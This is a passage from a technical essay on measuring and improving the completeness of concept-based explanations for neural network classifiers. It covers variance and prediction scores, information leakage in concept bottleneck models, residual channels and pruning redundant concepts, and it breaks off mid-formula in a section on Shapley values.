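The last column is calculated here, not taken from Niedermayer and colleagues. If d perpendicular unit vectors in a d-dimensional space are projected onto a K-dimensional subspace, the squared lengths of the projections add up to K. All d directions are equivalent for a random subspace, so each vector keeps K/d of its squared length on average. A random subspace therefore captures K/d of the variance on average, however unevenly the variance is spread over the directions. For 16 vectors in 3,096 dimensions, K/d is 0.52%.

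The real concept vectors cover 26 to 39 times as much variance as random ones would on average, so they are clearly related to how these layers vary. They still miss at least 86% of the variance. Niedermayer and colleagues attribute the low scores to the number of dimensions, since a large layer has many minor variations that a few concepts can't cover.

For this reason they also propose a thresholded version. It projects both the activations and the concept vectors onto the fewest principal components that together explain a share τ of the total variance. The thresholded score is the largest τ at which the projected concept vectors still capture practically all the variance of the projected activations. They rate scores from 50% to 70% as moderate, from 70% to 90% as substantial, and above 90% as comprehensive.

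The congestion control model reached about 76%. The other two models had moderate scores, but the text and the figure give different values. The text gives about 58% for streaming and 63% for attack detection, while the figure shows 64% for streaming and 58% for attack detection, so one of them probably has the labels swapped.

These better-looking numbers have almost nothing to do with the concepts. Two vectors in a plane span it unless they are parallel. Similarly, K vectors projected onto a space of k dimensions span all of it whenever k is at most K, barring an exact coincidence. They then capture 100% of the variance in that space. So the thresholded score is at least the variance share of the first K principal components, whatever concepts the vectors represent. It can't be much higher, because K vectors can't span K + 1 dimensions and the tolerance is meant only to absorb rounding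 errors.

Eight random vectors would therefore get about 76% in the congestion-control model too. Because 8 concepts outscored 16, Niedermayer and colleagues infer that a few well-defined concepts are sometimes worth more than many less relevant ones. But random vectors would produce the same pattern if the variance of the congestion-control layer is concentrated in fewer directions. The researchers validate both scores on synthetic data, but they don't run random vectors through the real models, which would have exposed the problem.

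### An example where the three scores disagree

Suppose a layer has three coordinates (z₁, z₂, z₃) with mean 0 and variances 100, 1 and 1. z₁ is independent of the other two, and z₂ always equals z₃. The model outputs one class if z₃ is positive and the other if it is negative, so its weight vector is (0, 0, 1). The classes are equally common, and the model is always right. The table compares three sets, each with a single concept vector along one of the axes.

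| Set | Prediction | Weights | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| {z₁} | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| {z₂} | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| {z₃} | 1 | 1 | 1% |

The set {z₁} covers 100 of the 102 units of variance but is useless for explaining the output. Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in general terms, noting that their score may omit features that vary little but determine the outcome.

The prediction-based score can't distinguish {z₂} from {z₃}, because z₂ predicts the output perfectly on all the available inputs. z₂ is a proxy concept, which the model doesn't use but which co-occurs with one it does use. The weight-based score does distinguish them, but it can be too low for vectors fitted to examples. A linear classifier trained on examples of the concept can't distinguish z₂ from z₃ either, and would normally give them equal weight. The resulting vector, (0, 0.71, 0.71), has a weight-based score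 of only 0.5, although it detects exactly what the model responds to.

The thresholded variance score gives even stranger results here. The vector of {z₃} is at right angles to z₁, the top principal component, so no threshold works, and the set has no completeness on the scale of Niedermayer and colleagues. If we tilt the vector about half a degree towards z₁, to (0.01, 0, 1), its projection onto the top component becomes small but nonzero. That projection spans the whole component, so the thresholded score jumps to 98%, which counts as comprehensive, while the plain variance share is still 1%.

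The example also shows that random directions can be too easy to beat as a control. Suppose someone fits a concept vector to two random sets of inputs by taking the difference between their mean activations. That difference varies most where the activations vary most, so a typical result points in the direction (10, 1, 1). It covers 96% of the variance but represents no concept. In a real layer, a fairer comparison for the streaming model's 13.33% would be 16 vectors fitted to randomly labelled inputs, which would probably score higher than 0.52%.

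Kůr and colleagues prove how far good coverage of the activations can guarantee good predictions. They consider three errors, each a root-mean-square distance over the inputs. The reconstruction error is the distance between the activation and a reconstruction of it from the concepts. The fidelity error is the distance between the model's outputs for the two. The completeness error is the smallest distance from the model's output that any readout of the concepts can achieve. Then

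completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where L is a limit on how much h can magnify a change in the activation. The first inequality holds because feeding the reconstruction into h is one possible readout, and the best readout is at least as good. A perfect reconstruction therefore guarantees perfect predictions.

An imperfect reconstruction may guarantee very little. Suppose the model in the example outputs the number z₃ itself instead of its sign, so L is 1. Reconstructing the activation from z₁ alone misses z₂ and z₃, which makes the reconstruction error √2, or about 1.41. The completeness error is 1, which is within the bound but no better than always guessing the average of z₃, because z₃ has a standard deviation of 1. When the model outputs the sign, the bound doesn't apply, because the output jumps at zero and there is no finite L. A low completeness error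 also doesn't guarantee a low reconstruction error. The set {z₃} predicts the output without error but has a reconstruction error of about 10.

### How much of the score comes from the readout

The prediction-based score depends on g as well as on the concepts. Yeh and colleagues allow g to be anything from a linear map to a deep network, and in their experiments they used a two-layer network with 500 hidden units. This network can still have many weights because g has to output a whole activation. For the VGG-16 layer, which has a 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position, that means 25,088 outputs and over 12 million weights in the second layer of g.

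Some flexibility in g is useful, since a linear readout fails on simple relationships like XOR. But a flexible g can also do computation of its own that raises the concepts' score. In the three-coordinate layer, the activations have only two free numbers, z₁ and the shared value of z₂ and z₃. The scores on any two random vectors give two equations for these numbers, so even a linear g recovers the activation exactly and the prediction-based score is 1. Real activations are less regular, but they also often occupy far fewer dimensions than the layer has, and a nonlinear g with scores from many positions can recover more.

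*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) tests measures by gradually replacing an explanation with random concepts, which should worsen its score. The measure of Yeh and colleagues failed this test, as did a similar one that reconstructs the activation and feeds it to the original model. Yeh and colleagues had compared their concepts with those from clustering, principal component analysis and their own search without the completeness term, which scored much lower. None of these comparisons shows what four random directions would have scored on the film reviews, so it is unclear how much of the 0.97 is due to the choice of concepts.

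Kumar and Ahuja argue that the readout should be as simple as possible, because it represents the reasoning a person has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. A complicated readout only moves the difficulty to a later step. They also want the readout to use everything people see in the explanation, including any importance values attached to the concepts, since otherwise those values could be wrong without affecting the score. Their measure, SURF, uses a linear readout that combines the concepts with these importance values, and it calculates the error over all classes instead of only the top one. It was the only measure that passed their test. Several discovery methods that had been rated as faithful to the model in earlier evaluations were unfaithful when measured with SURF.

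A linear readout still fails on XOR and doesn't rule out trivial sets such as the class weight vectors. I would trust a prediction-based score more if it were reported for both a linear and a flexible g, each alongside the score for the same number of random vectors.

*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) raises a related objection for models that predict partly from named concepts and partly from an unnamed side channel. The paper argues that a completeness score estimates how much task-relevant information the concepts contain, not how much the model relies on the side channel. In the extreme case, the model predicts from the side channel alone, yet the concepts may still contain enough information for a high score.

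Other measures avoid a trained readout by deleting concepts and measuring how much the model's performance drops. Kumar and Ahuja list several discovery methods that include such tests, which delete a concept by painting its image region grey, filling the region with plausible content, or setting the concept's score to zero. They distrust all of these tests. Setting a score to zero may not fully remove the concept, or may disturb others, and the altered activation may be unlike any that a real input produces, so the model's response may mean little.

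*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies both kinds of check to a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts and then computes its output from them alone. For each image, it tests whether the prediction stays the same when only the concepts that contribute most to it are kept, and whether those concepts are necessary. The experiments cover 50,000 ImageNet photos and 5,790 bird photos, with random concepts as a control. Because the model already computes its output from the named concepts, the checks don't require training a g to connect the two.

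### Agreement with the model

Yeh and colleagues measure accuracy against the true labels, so the earlier example, in which the classifier and the concept set disagree on 20% of the photos, would still score exactly 1. The score exceeds 1 if g yields a more accurate classifier than the original.

For the film reviews, a completeness score of 0.97 doesn't determine how often the model and its concept-based version disagree. The model is wrong on about 10% of reviews and the concept-based version on about 11.2%. They disagree on about 1.2% of reviews if their errors overlap as much as possible, and on about 21.2% if their errors never overlap.

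Feng and colleagues remove this ambiguity by replacing the labels with the model's own outputs. They also show that for a single yes-or-no concept and a model with two outputs, the readout needs no training, because the best one picks the model's more common output for each value of the concept. Suppose 40% of loan applicants are self-employed, and the model rejects 90% of them and 20% of everyone else. The best readout predicts "reject" for the self-employed and "accept" for the others, which matches the model for 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 84%, of applicants. The same counting would work for several concepts, but 20 yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, most of which would never occur in the test data.

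A simple model can agree closely with a network without matching its advantage over simpler methods. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple models to imitate networks that predict numbers. Some imitated the network closely but failed to reproduce this advantage, and in several cases they predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on it. The same could happen with concepts. If a crude rule already agrees with a classifier on 90% of inputs, a concept set that agrees on 92% may have captured little more than that rule. Reporting both agreement with the model and accuracy on the task would reveal this.

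Averages can also hide a complete failure on one class. If a concept set matches the animal classifier's accuracy on 49 species but never recognises the fiftieth, the overall score is still about 0.98, assuming all species are equally common and equally easy for the model. Yeh and colleagues define a version of their score for each class, which would show the failure.

### What to do with a low score

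Yeh and colleagues recommend that users who get a low score label more concepts that might be relevant and measure again. This works well if each relevant concept raises the score a little, but some concepts may raise it only in combination. In their example, the output is the XOR of m independent concepts, each present half the time, and any m − 1 of them predict the output no better than guessing. With five concepts, a user who adds them one at a time sees scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and might well give up before the fifth.

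A low score can also occur when no concept is missing. The set may include the right concept with a badly fitted vector, or g may be too simple or have too little training data. Adding concepts would then be the wrong remedy, so it makes sense to first try a better g and more examples for the existing vectors. If the score stays low, a concept is probably missing, but the score doesn't identify which one.

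## Finding the concepts missing from a labelled set

A labelled dataset has one row per input and one column per concept, and it does not record the concepts that nobody thought to include. CUB-200, a collection of 11,788 bird photos, has columns for 312 properties such as bill shape. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used CUB-200. They write that it is unclear whether the concept sets of such datasets are complete.

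Adding a concept to the labelled set means that someone has to judge all 11,788 photos again, so people choose the concepts in advance, based on what they expect to matter. Yeh and colleagues warn that such choices may encode confirmation bias. Researchers also leave out concepts that do have labels. Following an earlier study, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) used only 112 of the 312 bird properties in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, to get a better balance between photos with and without each property. A bird classifier may still rely on some of the other 200.

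### Four causes of a low score

If the completeness score stays at 0.7 even with a better readout and more data, the set may be missing a concept or a vector may be badly fitted. The layer may also encode a concept in a way that no single direction can capture, or the model may use some detail that people have no word for.

A useful first step is to fit the readout to the human labels instead of the concept scores. If the labels recover the model's output much better than the scores do, the set names the right concepts and the vectors are at fault. If the labels do no better, the model probably relies on something outside the set. (Labels are usually yes or no, though, and a model may respond to how strongly striped an animal is. A low result can then mean that the right concept needs a finer scale.)

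One can check for a bad fit by refitting the vector with new examples and seeing whether it changes. A badly fitted vector should change less as examples are added, and it should get better at detecting the concept in new inputs. Raman and colleagues ran a similar check on whole sets of concepts. For each concept, they found the other concepts with the nearest vectors, then retrained with a different random seed or slightly altered data and counted how many of those neighbours stayed the same. The neighbours often changed, both for the bird photos and for a dataset of simple shapes.

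If the vector settles but still detects the concept poorly, a small non-linear classifier on the same activations is worth trying next. For example, a concept may be present whenever two numbers in the layer have the same sign. As with XOR, a linear classifier can't capture this rule, but a small network can. Schwalbe treats the performance of such concept classifiers as a proxy for how well a layer encodes a concept. However, a flexible classifier may do part of the computation itself, so its success shows that the layer contains the necessary information, not that the network has combined it. If both classifiers fail despite plenty of examples, the layer probably doesn't carry the concept, in which case later layers can't use it.

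A missing concept and a detail that has no name are both information outside the set that affects the output, so no measurement on the activations can distinguish them, and people have to do it. One group looks at the relevant inputs and proposes a name, and a second group, which knows only the name, labels new inputs. If the second group's labels agree with each other and raise the completeness score, the detail is a missing concept. If nobody finds a name that works, there may be none, or the first group may have lacked the right expertise, such as a radiologist's when the inputs are medical scans.

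### Parity and proxies

Adding concepts one at a time can fail completely. In the XOR (parity) example from the previous section, the score stays at 0 until the last concept is added. Yeh and colleagues note that the sensitivity score of Kim and colleagues might miss these concepts too. A smooth version of "a XOR b" is a + b − 2ab, and its slope in the direction of a is 1 − 2b. Among the inputs with output 1, half have b = 0, where the slope is +1, and half have b = 1, where it is −1. Increasing a therefore raises the output for exactly half of these inputs, and Kim and colleagues discard concepts for which this fraction doesn't differ from one half. The same happens with more than two concepts.

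Testing concepts in groups would find the pattern, but 50 candidates form 1,225 pairs and about 2.1 million groups of five. Changing one concept in an input and keeping everything else fixed is easier. In the parity example, this flips the output every time.

A high score can also be misleading. Suppose a portrait classifier's output depends only on whether there is a necktie, which nobody labelled, and the concept set contains only "beard". Half the photos show a necktie, and in 95% of all the photos, beard and necktie are either both present or both absent. The label "beard" then predicts the classifier's output 95% of the time, and the completeness score is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, although the classifier doesn't use beards. The score drops to 0 on photos where beards and neckties are unrelated.

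To build such a test set deliberately, a researcher would already have to suspect neckties. The remaining 5% of the original photos can help a researcher who doesn't, because each shows a necktie without a beard or a beard without a necktie. In a collection of 10,000 photos, there are 500 of these, and a researcher who looks through them instead of accepting any score of 0.9 has a good chance of noticing the neckties.

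Using a concept vector instead of the labels can raise the score above 0.9. A "beard" vector fitted to these photos will probably point partly in the direction for neckties, so its score contains some information about neckties even though the vector is called "beard".

### How soft scores carry unnamed information

Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models. Such a model has a concept predictor for the named concepts and a label predictor that computes the output from the predicted concepts. The label predictor receives a yes or no for each concept in a hard bottleneck, and a probability for each in a soft one.

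Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so these concepts don't distinguish them. But the concept predictor may output 0.98 for fur and 0.96 for tail when the animal is a cat, and the reverse when it is a dog. The label predictor can then classify the animal by which number is larger. A person reading the explanation learns that the animal almost certainly has fur and a tail, but not why the model chose "cat".

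When the two parts are trained together, this trick can reduce the total loss substantially if the concept set is incomplete. With the usual logarithmic loss, lowering a correct probability from 0.98 to 0.96 adds about 0.02 to the loss, while telling cats from dogs instead of guessing reduces it by up to 0.69. If the set also contained a concept that separates cats from dogs, the label predictor could use that concept, and the hint would reduce the loss very little.

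Leakage also occurs when the concept predictor is trained without reference to the later task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a concept predictor on handwritten digits to recognise two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", after removing every four and five from the data. Both true labels were therefore "no" for every image and could not help predict anything. Yet a second network, which received only the predictor's two output probabilities, told odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

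The probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, so it also contains information about where the image lies among the other digits. The "four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Concepts defined by random hyperplanes also leaked information, and they leaked more information as Mahinpei and colleagues used more of them.

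In another experiment, they deliberately left out a concept. The task was to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers x, y and z are positive, and the bottleneck had concepts for the signs of x and y but not z. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. The best possible AUC from the signs of x and y alone is 0.875. The jointly trained soft bottleneck reached 0.999, and each of its two concept scores predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75. Anyone who judged completeness by how well the concept scores predict the label would wrongly conclude that the task depends only on the signs of x and y.

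Rounding the scores to yes or no blocks most of this leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used datasets designed so that the concepts carry no information about the label. Soft models still classified them accurately, while the accuracy of hard models fell to about 0.5, as it should. But the gap between a soft and a hard model doesn't measure only leakage, because a probability of 0.6 for "fur" may reflect real uncertainty, which rounding removes. Havasi and colleagues add that hard models usually predict each concept separately, so they can't represent that fur and scales exclude each other. Hard scores can also leak. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digit images than one might expect.

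In another experiment, a model kept its representations of the concepts "is a one", "is a two" and "is a three" uncorrelated. Each concept was still predictable from the dimensions assigned to the others, because uncorrelated quantities can be statistically dependent.

### Measuring leakage

The formal definitions use mutual information. I(A; B) is the average amount, in bits, that knowing A tells one about B. Let Cᵢ be the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it, and Y the task label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms:

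- task leakage, where I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), so the score tells more about the task than the true concept does
- inter-concept leakage, where I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), so the score for one concept tells too much about another

In the digit experiment, the true labels carry 0 bits about whether a digit is odd. An accuracy of 69% means the two scores together carry at least 0.11 of the one bit needed.

Scores are continuous, so mutual information has to be estimated. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate it with classifiers and find that the stability of the estimate depends on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. Their controlled experiments use synthetic data, and they leave real datasets to future work.

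*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a score that compares the learned concepts with the true ones. It sorts the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the task label, weakest first. As the bottleneck grows in that order, it measures how much better the learned concepts predict the task than the true ones do, and then averages the positive gaps:

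LEAK = (1 / kZ) Σₗ max(gapₗ, 0)

Here k is the number of concepts, and Z scales the result so that values near 1 mean heavy leakage. The calculation starts with the least relevant concepts because they should be useless, so any success with them suggests leakage. In one of the paper's examples, a model that predicts "male" encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Such a flaw is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce accuracy on the task.

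A set that scores 0 on this measure can still be incomplete, since a hard bottleneck with half its concepts missing would score 0. A complete set can also leak. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes leakage as a failure of minimality, but of each concept's representation rather than of the set of concepts. A representation of "fur" is minimal if it contains information about fur and nothing else. A set with no superfluous concepts can still have scores that contain information beyond the concepts they represent.

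Leakage can be a clue that concepts are missing. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if soft scores predict the task much better than hard ones, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task, or experts may need to split them into finer ones.

### Inputs with the same labels and different outputs

The most direct way to find missing concepts is to start with inputs whose concept labels lead to a wrong prediction of the model's output. Each is paired with another input that has the same concept labels but a different model output. Whatever causes the model to treat the two differently is missing from the set. Any two photos differ in many ways, so one collects many pairs and groups the photos by output. If "beard" were the only concept, one would compare clean-shaven people whom the classifier puts in different classes. If neckties appeared in only one class, that would suggest "necktie" as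 a missing concept.

Sorting the inputs by the length of the activation's residual instead is less reliable, because a long residual may have no effect on the output. In the three-coordinate layer from the previous section, the set {z₃} predicted the output perfectly but left a residual of about 10.

Comparing piles doesn't always identify the missing concept. Neckties come with collars and jackets, so the name people settle on may be another proxy. The method also can't find a concept that never varies in the available photos. In the parity example, it works only when a single concept is missing. If the set lacks both a and b, one pile contains the inputs that have exactly one of them and the other contains the rest. Each concept is then present in half of each pile, so a person comparing the piles one property at a time finds no difference.

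### Residual channels

One can let a model learn the missing concept instead of asking people to spot it. A residual channel gives the label predictor extra numbers besides the named concepts. For example, a post-hoc concept bottleneck model computes concept scores from a trained network's activations and fits a simple classifier to the scores. In the residual version, a second predictor then corrects that classifier using the whole activation. If the correction improves accuracy a lot, the named concepts left out something useful.

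Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units to a hard bottleneck. They use it to estimate

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

which is the information that the concepts c give about the label y, as a share of what the concepts and the input x give together. The necktie example shows how this differs from an accuracy-based score. If the portrait classifier is always right, "beard" supplies 0.71 of the one bit needed, so C is 0.71 where the accuracy-based score was 0.9. The lower number is a better warning, though it doesn't reveal that the classifier ignores beards.

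Because the channel has only a few units, people can look at the inputs that switch each one on. Havasi and colleagues say that some units may match a concept people understand, which can then be added to the named set, while others may remain uninterpretable. A unit need not stand for one concept. Eight yes-or-no units have 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 bird species in CUB-200 its own code, and a channel that did this would encode the species label instead of a missing concept.

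Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether an unlabelled unit learns a concept that is known to be missing. Their model had one unit each for the signs of x and y, and a third, unlabelled unit that could have learned the sign of z. The third unit's average AUC for predicting the sign of z was 0.4, plus or minus 0.4 across runs, and it sometimes carried information about x and y instead. The average may make the unit look worse than it was, because an unlabelled unit could just as well learn "z is negative", which gives an AUC near 0 even though the unit contains the concept. Still, a method that finds the concept in only some runs is of limited use when nobody knows what to look for.

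Espinosa Zarlenga tested a much larger channel on the bird photos. With only 22 of the labelled concepts, a bottleneck model with very little leakage identified the species in 47.6% of photos. A model with 500 extra unnamed units reached 73.3% and detected the named concepts about equally well. The difference of almost 26 points roughly indicates how much the 22 concepts leave out, but the experiment doesn't show which concepts are missing.

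A known risk of training a large channel is that the label predictor may ignore the named concepts, so that correcting a wrong concept by hand doesn't improve the prediction. To counter this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that penalises the model if it still gets the species wrong when the true concepts replace the predicted ones. The 73.3% model used this term, and its accuracy rose further when it was given correct concepts.

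The paper calls leakage benign if the unnamed part holds all the information about the label that the concepts lack, and the information in each named concept sits in the part that changes when someone corrects that concept. To see whether the large model uses its concepts sensibly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights for each species in both models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, compared with 4.45 for two low-leakage models trained with different random seeds. Without the extra loss term, the overlap was only 2.01.

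This is decent evidence that the large model uses the named concepts much as the low-leakage model does. It is weaker evidence that the concepts explain the predictions, because the combined effect of 500 small weights can exceed that of five large ones. The accuracy figures suggest that the small weights matter a great deal.

"Incomplete" also means different things for the two designs. In a strictly hard bottleneck, the yes-or-no answers determine the output, so they are complete for that model by construction, even if they are poor for identifying birds. Adding a channel improves the model but makes the same 22 concepts incomplete as an explanation of it.

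### Concepts proposed by language models

Language models can list candidate concepts with little effort. Researchers usually ask a language model which features distinguish the classes, remove duplicates, and have a second model, trained on pictures and text, rate how well each photo matches each phrase. These ratings replace the 11,788 human judgements per concept. Researchers then add the candidates to the set and keep those that raise the completeness score on held-out inputs.

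Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models built this way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and concludes that their concept sets lack some of the information in the input. This is plausible, but poor ratings or an insufficiently flexible readout could also explain the lower accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues warn that automatic labelling introduces noise that is hard to quantify. The method may be unusable for specialised tasks, because it needs concepts that can be put into words and a model that understands them in that field.

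A language model also draws its suggestions from general information about birds and squirrels, without access to the classifier under study. If asked for the features of a squirrel, it will probably mention a bushy tail, which the classifier may not use, and leave out the grass that Yeh and colleagues found. Descriptions of the two piles of photos from the previous method would make a better prompt, because the differences between the piles come from the classifier's behaviour.

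The test at the end needs a control, because adding a hundred irrelevant phrases may also raise the completeness score. Ratings are soft scores, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even random concepts let more information through as their number grows. One can compare the candidates with an equal number of unrelated phrases, then repeat the comparison with ratings rounded to yes or no. The candidates that survive should also be tested on fresh data, because about ten of 200 worthless candidates would pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance.

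For text, and for software pipelines in particular, a language model can itself predict the concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues describe typed decision models, in which a language model answers a fixed list of questions about an input and a rule written by the developer turns the answers into a decision, such as whether a software agent may take its next action. They count this as a concept bottleneck model with the questions as its concepts, so a question missing from the list is a missing concept. Since the rule isn't trained, it can't learn to exploit small differences in the answers' probabilities, and a missing question should show up as wrong decisions on inputs whose answers look unremarkable.

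### Intervening on the residual

None of the searches so far shows that the model uses what they find. Testing that requires changing the residual and checking whether the output changes. A researcher can keep the part of the activation that lies in the span of the concept vectors, replace the residual with one from another input, and run the rest of the network. If the output changes, the model relies on something outside the span. Using a residual from a real input usually keeps the activation more realistic than setting the residual to zero.

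The result depends on which input supplies the residual. In the necktie example, suppose the classifier reads neckties from a direction at right angles to the "beard" vector. If the residual comes from a random photo, the necktie and the output both change half the time, which would show that the set is missing a concept despite its completeness score of 0.9. If the residual comes from a photo with the same "beard" label, the necktie changes in only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of cases. Random swaps therefore make the missing concept easier to detect, but they create many combinations that are rare in real photos, such as a beard without a necktie, and the network may behave oddly on those.

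The reverse intervention is also worth doing at the same time. Keeping the residual and changing the score on "beard" doesn't change the output, which shows that the classifier doesn't use beards. Both results will be less clear if the beard vector points partly in the necktie direction, as a fitted vector probably would, because changing the beard score would then also change the necktie a little.

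If swapping the residual changes the output, the labelled set is missing something, but the change doesn't identify what. One can narrow the search by swapping the residual along one direction at a time, then looking at the inputs with extreme values on the directions that change the output most. This extracts concepts from the activations instead of guessing them, and the extracted concepts again need names.

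### When a partial set is enough

Many questions don't require a complete concept set. Testing whether a classifier reacts to a watermark requires only a good vector for the watermark and an intervention on it, however many other concepts remain unlabelled. A complete set is necessary for claims that rule out other concepts, such as the claim that a medical classifier relies only on recognised signs of disease. Yeh and colleagues describe how these two cases can be confused when several concepts are mildly related to a prediction but the one that decides it remains undiscovered.

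Espinosa Zarlenga defends partial explanations because experts often explain their own reasoning only in part. When the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage can explain no more of the task than one with leakage and is much less accurate, so Espinosa Zarlenga sees no argument for choosing it. However, an assessor may want a guarantee that nothing except the listed answers reaches the final decision, and only a hard bottleneck provides this.

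The side-channel model of Havasi and colleagues lets the user choose, for each prediction, whether to use a channel of unnamed units. The channel makes the model more accurate, but the named concepts then explain only part of the output. If the user turns it off, the model averages over the values that the unnamed units usually take for those concepts, so the prediction depends on the named concepts alone.

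## Removing concepts the explanation does not need

Some of the concepts added in a search for missing ones will repeat what the set already contained. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the example of "has red breast" and "has red chest", which both help to recognise a robin but mean nearly the same thing.

Pruning methods range from comparing pairs of vectors, which takes a fraction of a second, to testing every subset, which is infeasible for a few dozen concepts. Methods that need more computation do not always give stronger guarantees.

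### Merging near-duplicates

The method that takes the least computation compares the concept vectors two at a time. Yeh and colleagues reduced 70 concept vectors to 53 by dropping one of any two whose inner product was above 0.95, which for vectors of length one means an angle of less than about 18 degrees. Seventy vectors form only 2,415 pairs, and comparing them requires neither the model nor a readout.

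Merging concept vectors that are very close together leaves no two that close, but it may reduce completeness. If two vectors of length one have an inner product of 0.95, each still has a part of length 0.31 at right angles to the other, and the model's output may depend on that part. Completeness is therefore worth measuring again after merging.

The method also misses redundancy that involves more than two vectors. It would keep all three of the earlier vectors u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and w = (1, 1), although w is the sum of the other two. The order of the comparisons can also affect how many vectors remain. Suppose b lies between a and c, 15 degrees from each. Dropping b leaves a and c, while dropping a and c leaves only b.

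If the concepts start out as phrases, one can compare the phrases instead. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* turns each phrase into a vector with a text model and drops any phrase whose cosine similarity with one already kept is above 0.9. Together with other filters, such as a 30-character limit, this reduced the average from 26.42 to 17.49 concepts per class on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes. Comparing phrases can't reveal that beards and neckties nearly always appear together in a particular photo collection, because their names have little in common.

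### Fitting a sparse predictor

Another cheap method is to train the readout so that it ignores as many concepts as possible. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, do this for image classifiers with a concept bottleneck. They fit the weights W of the final layer, which turns concept scores into class scores, by minimising

prediction loss + λ [ (1 − α) ½‖W‖₂² + α‖W‖₁ ]

Here ‖W‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights, ‖W‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts. The ‖W‖₁ part pushes many weights to exactly zero. If a concept's weights are zero for every class, the output does not depend on it, so one can delete it.

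This takes one fit for each λ, but the penalty depends on the size of the weights as well as their number, so the resulting set may not be minimal. Suppose a and b are duplicates and a good prediction needs a total weight of 2 on them. The sum of absolute values is 2 whether a gets all the weight or each gets 1. But the sum of squares is 4 if a gets all the weight and 2 if they share it equally, so a penalty that combines the two sums favours keeping both duplicates. Merging near-duplicates before fitting avoids this problem.

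A sparse final layer also shortens individual explanations more than it shrinks the vocabulary. Srivastava and colleagues compare models by their number of effective concepts, roughly the number of concepts the final layer uses per class. A classifier of 200 bird species that uses five concepts per species could still need up to 1,000 concepts in total.

### Dropping one concept at a time

A more direct test is to remove one concept, refit the readout and see whether completeness falls. Testing 53 concepts this way takes 53 refits. But deleting every concept that seemed unnecessary can make completeness fall sharply.

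Suppose a set contains two duplicate concepts, a and b, and a separate concept, c. Completeness is 0.6 for {a}, {b} and {a, b}, 0.4 for {c}, and 1 for {a, c}, {b, c} and the full set. Removing either a or b alone from the full set leaves completeness at 1, but removing both lowers it by 0.6.

The remedy is to make each deletion permanent before testing the next concept:

1. Choose the lowest acceptable completeness score and check that the full set reaches it.
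2. Remove one concept, refit the readout and measure completeness again.
3. If the score is still acceptable, leave the concept out. Otherwise put it back and keep it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every concept has had its turn.

With a threshold of 0.95, this procedure removes a and then can remove neither b nor c. Starting with b would have left {a, c} instead.

If adding concepts never lowers completeness, the result is always inclusion-minimal. Suppose concept b stayed because the score was too low without it. Later steps only make the set smaller, so removing b at the end would leave a subset of a set that had already scored too low, and by assumption a subset can't score higher.

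*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) uses the same procedure for single images. A greedy search first collects concepts until their values guarantee the predicted class, whatever the values of the remaining concepts. Since this set may be larger than necessary, a second step tests each concept in turn and removes it if the guarantee holds without it.

Adding a concept never lowers completeness with the best possible readout, but it may with a trained readout g. An extra concept gives g more weights to adjust, so g may fit noise in the training data and do worse on held-out inputs. Refitting g on the same concepts from a different random start also gives a slightly different score. The procedure may therefore keep an unneeded concept because g happened to fit badly without it, or delete a useful one because g happened to fit well without it.

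The size of the test set adds to the noise. An accuracy of 90% measured on 2,965 images, as in the animal experiment, has a standard error of about half a percentage point. It helps to refit g several times before each decision, to repeat the whole procedure until it removes nothing more, and to measure the final set on fresh data. The threshold should also stay fixed. Someone who compares each set only with the previous one, and accepts a loss of 0.002 each time, could lose 0.1 over 50 deletions without noticing.

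### Ranking by Shapley value

Dropping a concept from the full set shows its contribution only when all the others are present. ConceptSHAP, an importance score proposed by Yeh and colleagues, averages its contribution over all possible subsets of the others. It adapts the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint profit among the partners who earned it. For a set C of m concepts, the value of concept i is

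sᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S) ]

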